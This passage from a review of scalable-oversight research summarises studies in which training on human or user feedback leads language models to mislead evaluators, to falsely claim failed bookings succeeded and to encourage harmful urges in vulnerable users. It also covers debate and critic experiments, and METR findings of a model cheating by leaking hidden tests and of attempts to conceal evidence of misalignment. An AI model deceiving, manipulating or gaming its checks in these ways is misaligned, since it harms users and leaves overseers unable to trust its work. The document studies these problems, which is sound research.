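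The false approval rates cover the same questions before and after training, so the rise means the wrong outputs became more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes began the reading task by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it argued consistently, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and made up better evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

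The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the evaluator caught the untrained model's wrong program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

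Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. A few gullible people don't explain the averages either, since the error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every setup.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less. On the reading task, people often marked these models' answers as "unsure", because training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument. These results support the explanation that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to convince people.

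The reading results need some caution, apart from any criticism of the training. There were only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been wrong half the time, and the evaluators were already wrong more than 40% of the time before the model was trained. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had little ability to judge the answers even before the training. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time.

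The programming task is a fairer test in this respect, because its evaluators started with more skill and still got much worse.

### The missing stories

The more serious doubt is about how the model came to write convincing wrong answers. In a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems with the reading task.

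During training, both reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Without the story, a reward model can't check whether a quotation is real or an answer is right, so it can only reward arguments that sound good.

The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in about 86 to 88% of cases. When they reran the original setup, the trained model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. It had apparently learned to argue for an answer without working out which one was correct.

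They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which handles longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training on this general model of human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (their training curve, measured separately, runs from 36% to 70%).

To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. They had defined *reward hacking*, a model's exploitation of flaws in its reward, as accuracy falling while the reward rose, and this no longer happened. Elsewhere in the post, they conclude that the two problems were entirely responsible for the reward hacking. This test contradicts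 that conclusion, because the hacking disappeared while both problems remained. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed, but they didn't test those two separately.

The definition is also stricter than this question requires. The approval gap still widens if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, provided that people respond to arguments as the reward model does.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said they had withheld the story to simulate evaluators who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with fewer resources than the largest developers may still have to do so. They continued to call the deception unintended because they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for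 doing so, but they granted that intention is a matter of degree.

This defends the experiment as a study of evaluators who can't check, but it makes the reward model a poor stand-in for the people in the same study, who had the passage and could at least look up a quotation. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the other model's inputs, so readers could hardly have noticed the restriction.

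The critique also has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and repeated none of the human evaluations. Nobody knows how often people would approve the wrong answers that their 72%-accurate model still gives, and the selection example suggests the rate could well be high. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test whether it had. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

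People did approve 65% of the wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing, and that measurement still holds. But the critique undermines the claim that a standard training process produces such a model. In the original reading task, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Once both could read the story, the model could earn reward more easily by being right. I therefore treat the original result as evidence about tasks that neither the model nor the evaluator can handle, which are the tasks that worry pessimists most.

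### Training on users' ratings

Companies can also train models on ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a chat. These ratings cost nothing to collect, but a user may rate a reply before finding out whether it was any good, and the model can infer from the conversation what that user likes to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Micah Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.) They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

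One of the simulated tasks was to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant would claim that the booking had succeeded, or carry on as though it had never tried. Sometimes it questioned the trip itself, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. This is the same problem as in Lang and colleagues' example of a hidden error message, except that the evaluator here is a customer rather than someone reading a log.

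Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated therapy users who described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. At first every user rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then had only a vulnerable 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart by their descriptions and encouraged only that 2%.

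This would hardly show up in averages. Suppose 2 vulnerable users in 100 get harmful advice and approve of it, while the other 98 get good advice and approve of that. The approval gap is then 2 points and the wrong share is 2%, even though every answer the two vulnerable users approve of is harmful.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also mostly missed the change. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. This is arguably worse than no remedy, because the better scores could persuade a developer that the problem had gone away.

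Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking. Users soon discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but they may never realise why the assistant discouraged them from booking one.

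The simulated users are the main weakness of the study. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the users reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit in this way, because a model normally has no information about the individual who will rate its answer and can only use tricks that work on most people.

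*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar effects with a different measure. It counted how often two Llama models made definite positive claims without any basis, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was negative. Users who can't yet check a claim are likely to rate a pleasant one highly.

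Effects can be much smaller when only some of the feedback is bad. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained a model on conversations with users, some of whom were biased. The model's rate of deceptive answers rose from 26.9% to 30.5% when 10% of the users were biased, and to 33.5% when half were. Both increases are relative to the original model, so part of each may come from training on conversations rather than from the biased users.

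Pessimists expect the problem to be worst on long tasks, but there is little evidence from training to test this. Williams and colleagues mostly studied conversations of one or two turns. They also tried optimising over as many as ten steps, which in theory should give a model more room to manipulate the user. Harmful behaviour didn't increase noticeably, but training became so unstable that they attributed this result to their method and drew no conclusion about longer tasks.

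## Experiments that give the evaluator AI help

The people who judged outputs in the training experiments had no AI help. Optimists expect evaluators to have plenty, because a model whose work is hard for people to check may also be able to help them check it. OpenAI's plan for alignment research relied on such help, and Leike co-wrote the company's 2022 and 2024 papers testing it.

Researchers have mainly tried two kinds of help. With *critiques*, a model points out flaws in an output and the evaluator decides whether they are real. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.

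### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries by imitating criticisms people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was. Reviewers who saw the criticisms could adopt, edit or ignore each one, and add their own.

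Reviewers with AI help found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone, in roughly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers without help. The help also lowered their approval, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

A reviewer who sees eight AI criticisms may accept some that are wrong. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and later judge the reviewers' criticisms. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so the share of false alarms hardly changed. The number of false alarms still rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because reviewers with help made more criticisms of every kind.

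A helper can also fail to report a flaw that it has some ability to detect. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as the models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

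### Critiques of code

OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explained each one in writing. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train the critic with RLHF. Inserting the bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a contractor who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique missed it.

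CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

It also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques tended to report more real bugs but also more imaginary ones, so McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between the two but not eliminate the trade-off. They don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

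In another test, contractors edited critiques that CriticGPT had written. The edited critiques were more thorough than those the contractors wrote alone and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone. The contractors mainly helped by removing mistakes, which fits Christiano's argument that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

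McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. But the critic found hundreds of errors in real training answers that people had approved.

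Neither experiment trained a new model on the assisted reviewers' verdicts to see whether its work improved. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would help, but warn that critics could introduce consistent biases. A model trained on the assisted verdicts might then exploit the critic's systematic errors instead of the reviewer's.

### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. If the question is whether a lease allows subletting, for example, one copy of a model argues that it does and another argues that it doesn't. In the usual version, each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, then they respond to each other for several rounds. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer.

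In training, the winning debater would receive the reward. If one debater invents a clause, the other can ask to see it, so inventing clauses should stop being a good way to win. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments with human judges test whether debate helps the judge and don't train the debaters.

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one of two possible answers, assigned at random, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, though an ordinary chatbot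 hasn't been told to defend a wrong answer.

These experiments report accuracy rather than an approval gap. A debate judge approves one of two answers, and exactly one is correct, so the gap is always zero. The wrong share is the percentage of debates in which the judge picks the wrong answer.

### Why debate failed at first and later helped

The early human studies were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers and found no benefit. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a counterargument to each side. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments and 72.2% with the counterarguments as well. These differences were small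 enough to be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with questions from the same collection, which are about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Most of their debaters had competitive debating experience. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show them short quotations that the software had checked against the text. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

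*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then reported a similar improvement with AI debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

| Study and debaters | What the judge could see of the story | Rounds | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
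| Parrish and colleagues, people | The story, with a time limit, and selected extracts | 2 | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, people | Checked quotations | 2.7 on average | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Checked quotations | 3.8 on average | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Checked quotations | 3 | 60% (no help), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

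The most important difference is probably how much the judge already knew. In the two-turn study, even the comparison group could read the story and the extracts the arguers had chosen. The arguments could add little further evidence, and judges had to read them within the same five-minute limit. In the later studies, judges knew almost nothing about the story until an expert quoted it.

Access to evidence doesn't explain the whole benefit, though. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a single expert with quotations raised accuracy by 18 points over no help, and adding an opposing expert raised it by another 10. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but their judges still did worse. When these consultants argued for the wrong answer, they persuaded the judge 40% of the time. In about half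 of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from the consultant that an opposing debater could have supplied.

Checked quotations also matter, because without them a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their claim to debates with verifiable evidence. Judges in the earlier work also had extracts from the story, so quotations alone weren't enough.

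The effect of extra turns is harder to isolate. Going from one turn to two didn't help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. But debates that stop early may differ in other ways, and none of these studies changed only the number of turns while keeping the judge's access to the story fixed. In Khan and colleagues' AI debates, letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy.

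GPT-4 didn't help judges in 2023, possibly because it debated poorly. It repeated quotations and often failed to answer its opponent. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and 74% of the time when it defended the right answer, so the false approval rate was 13% and the false rejection rate was 26%. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had their debaters write 16 versions of each argument and used another model to choose the most persuasive.

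### When the judge lacks knowledge

A judge who can't see a short story would understand it if given the text, but an evaluator of advanced technical work may have every page and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares several kinds of task with models as judges. On tasks without a hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

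Human judges haven't done much better with unfamiliar subjects. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first read an argument for each possible answer, much like a one-turn debate. They finished at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, both below the model's 75%, and the study found no significant overall benefit from reading the arguments.

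The human evaluators did catch some of the model's errors. Each participant had one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the total overstates people's own ability to catch errors. Per 100 questions, participants corrected about 9 of the model's 25 wrong answers but gave wrong answers on about 13 of the 75 it had got right, so they scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by approving every answer. Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

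More time and internet access didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate when checking its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

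Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues with more encouraging results, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people without it. On factual questions, the people using the chatbot may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model otherwise. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it helps less as models learn more.

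Debate did help in the newest of these human studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and no story was hidden from the judges. The judges were laypeople, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

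Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with consultancy it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 16-point gain from debate overstates what judges learned, because guessing at random would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%. In a separate group that later discussed its verdicts, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate. This group started close to chance, so its gain is a fairer measure, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

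Even at 63%, people remained far below the 84% and 88% in the experiments with checked quotations. We can't attribute this gap to the missing quotations alone, because the studies differ in many other ways. For example, Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited people with false beliefs. Still, strong debaters didn't make these judges reliable. A quarter of the judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong.

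Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting did not significantly help groups of AI judges. Among individual AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Developers who replace human judges with cheap models therefore can't assume that results from human judges will hold.

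### When the overseen model grows stronger

For a developer, the trend in accuracy matters more than a single figure, because the supervised model keeps improving while people's abilities stay roughly the same. Encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues found that as models got larger, their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise.

Khan and colleagues also found that, in debates with AI judges, selecting more persuasive arguments helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, and judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants, who argued without an opponent, made judges less accurate. The model that selected the arguments couldn't read the story, much like the reward models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In the debates, having an opponent who could read it seems to have kept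 this selection from favoring persuasive but unfounded arguments. However, choosing among 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a judge than full training does.

Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters. The judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debate and fell from 80% to 74% with consultancy. They admit that a strong dishonest strategy might exist that their debaters didn't find. On harder questions, both sides might also make arguments too complicated for the judge to follow.

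*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured the difference in ability more directly, using games in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. It rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91% of the available points. It then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model checking a stronger one that becomes the next overseer. For a 400-point difference in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

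These results are compatible with the better trends because Khan and colleagues improved both debaters together, while Engels studied players of unequal ability. Debate can become more informative as both sides improve, and a weak overseer can still lose to a much stronger system. The percentages from Engels are success rates in particular games between AI systems, so they don't measure how often a person would approve bad work.

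Carro and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI judge, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. These results support using debate instead of a single AI evaluator, but not treating the judge's verdict as ground truth.

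### Long and fuzzy tasks

Most of these experiments used short tasks with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers disputed claims about COVID-19, but disputed claims can still have clear factual answers, and the study scored each one as true or false. Judges had no access to the underlying articles.

The summary experiment came closer to a fuzzy task, since reviewers had to decide which omissions mattered. The "flawless" ChatGPT answers were also responses to ordinary open-ended tasks. In both cases, though, researchers had no full account of what was wrong and had to rely on agreement among reviewers or a planted flaw instead.

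None of these experiments tested work that takes days. The 50-minute code reviews dealt mostly with short snippets, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many parts of a program. When a critic points to one bad line, the reviewer can check that line. If a project fails because several reasonable decisions don't fit together, the reviewer may need to understand the whole project to understand the criticism.

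With long work, both answers are often bad, and a judge who must choose between them also cannot reject both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a more realistic format, in which the judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's argument and assigns a reward. A judge could then reject a business plan without approving a rival one. The judge would still have to decide whether the critic's predictions about the business were right, which neither side could settle by quoting the plan.

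## Evidence from real work and deployed products

Experimenters choose the task, the flaws and the time limit, so the error rates they measure may not carry over to everyday work. Researchers can instead look more closely at work that has already passed a check, such as code that passed its tests or a chatbot update that users liked. This can show how large the approval gap is in practice, but it rarely establishes the cause, and it counts only the faults that somebody has since noticed.

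### Code changes that passed their tests

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for AI coding, uses automated tests as its evaluators. Its 500 problems come from issues that were reported and later fixed in open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change without seeing the tests. To succeed, the change must pass tests that check whether the issue is fixed and tests that check that nothing else broke.

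In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared these test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub, much as they normally review code. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. They could accept (merge) a change or ask for revisions.

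The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their merge rates, corrected for how strict they were, averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

To calculate the correction, METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. Without the correction, the average gap is 35 points.

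Dividing the merge rate by 0.68 gives the true share of good changes only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, a merge rate of 34% would mean about 41% of the changes were good, rather than 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged more of its test-passing changes functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems where an earlier model had failed them, but with poor code quality.

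Untidy code may still meet the intent of someone who needs a script to run once and doesn't care about a project's conventions, but a maintainer has to work with the code for years. Untidiness doesn't explain the whole gap, though. METR also tried a looser standard that passed a change if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met roughly this standard, and the AI models' corrected scores were still only about half their test scores.

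The maintainers caught faults that the tests missed, which counts against relying on tests alone and, if anything, in favour of expert review. Conditions were good for human evaluators, because the maintainers knew the projects well and the human-written fixes for these problems changed only about 17 lines on average. The study can't show how many faults the maintainers missed, because their verdict was the ground truth.

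METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their code when maintainers request changes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could have fixed many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, although METR told them the changes had passed tests.

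The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing the changes, so part of the difference may come from individual reviewers' standards.

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
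| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. METR is confident only that the horizons are much longer when tests grade the work than when maintainers do. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimated difference is about sevenfold.

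According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months. On that assumption, a sevenfold shortfall would take about 8 to 17 months to close. Newer models have since come out.

Becker's argument is about how soon agents will do work that maintainers accept, and it doesn't imply that tests will become better evaluators. If both horizons doubled at the same rate, agents would soon reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard, but they would then be at nearly six hours by the tests' standard. METR found that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year. The estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it includes only models that were the best available at their release,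 so we can't tell from these data whether the gap is growing.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, none of which OpenAI's o3 model had solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

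In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem description. A correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.

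In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description hadn't asked for. For example, one description reported that a mathematical function missed a solution to certain equations. The original programmer had fixed two other problems in the same change, and the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested fix but still failed the tests.

The 59.4% applies to problems that o3 often failed, where one would expect to find tests that reject correct work. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. There may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't audit.

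METR found much less of this error. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. The two results are compatible because a test that would reject some good solutions can still be right to reject the one a model submitted, and METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random. If METR's figure is too low, agents should have somewhat higher scores and the 24-point gap is too large. But maintainers would still refuse about half of the passing changes, because that finding doesn't depend on the changes that failed.

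A model can also pass a flawed test by memorizing the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter, recalled from the software's release history. Tests like these reject equally correct solutions from models that haven't seen the original.

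OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, while a team of experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken.

Some of these tasks had the more familiar fault of tests that check too little, which produces false approvals because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. No other category showed a larger difference between the two reviews.

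The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed, since the two shares add up to about 110%. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to match a hidden requirement, and others may be incomplete fixes, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### When a model cheats on the test

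The errors so far came from the tests, but a model can also look for ways to pass without doing the task, and this can largely determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a different set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

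| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. The estimates vary this much because they depend on the task length at which the model's success rate falls to one half, which for a strong model can be measured only with the longest tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

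This gives pessimists some support, since cheating was evidently common on at least some of the long tasks, where their prediction matters most. But METR didn't report how the cheating rate changed with task length, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

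All three estimates count undetected cheating as success. METR was fairly reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be hard to interpret from outside. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

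### Twice the output, less review

METR's maintainers looked carefully at a few hundred changes, but a company that writes code with AI may have to review tens of thousands. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

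| | Before or early in the rise of AI use | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number without one rose from about 61 to 245, and the number that no other person had reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

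He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The merge rate declined slightly, though they describe it as essentially flat. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written work soon after merging it. Within seven days of an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase 5.3 points more often than after another change, but they also opened a change that added a new feature 4.8 points more often. This suggests that they were busier overall, rather than busy with repairs.

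One explanation is that the review was sound. The AI-written changes may have been about as good as the human ones, and AI reviewers may have caught problems that people used to catch. Some evidence supports this. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.

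The other explanation is that faults went unnoticed. Merging is a form of approval, so a steady merge rate can't show that the approvals were right. Reverts are better evidence, but they happen only after somebody has noticed a fault, traced it to a change and decided to undo the change rather than fix it. Suppose that 5% of merged changes have a serious fault and people find and revert a fifth of those, which makes the revert rate 1%. If the faulty share rose to 8% while people, now busier, found and reverted only an eighth of the faulty changes, the revert rate would still be 1%.

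By April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones, and He and colleagues lacked the records to tell which. They say their measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability, so they can't rule out a decline in quality.

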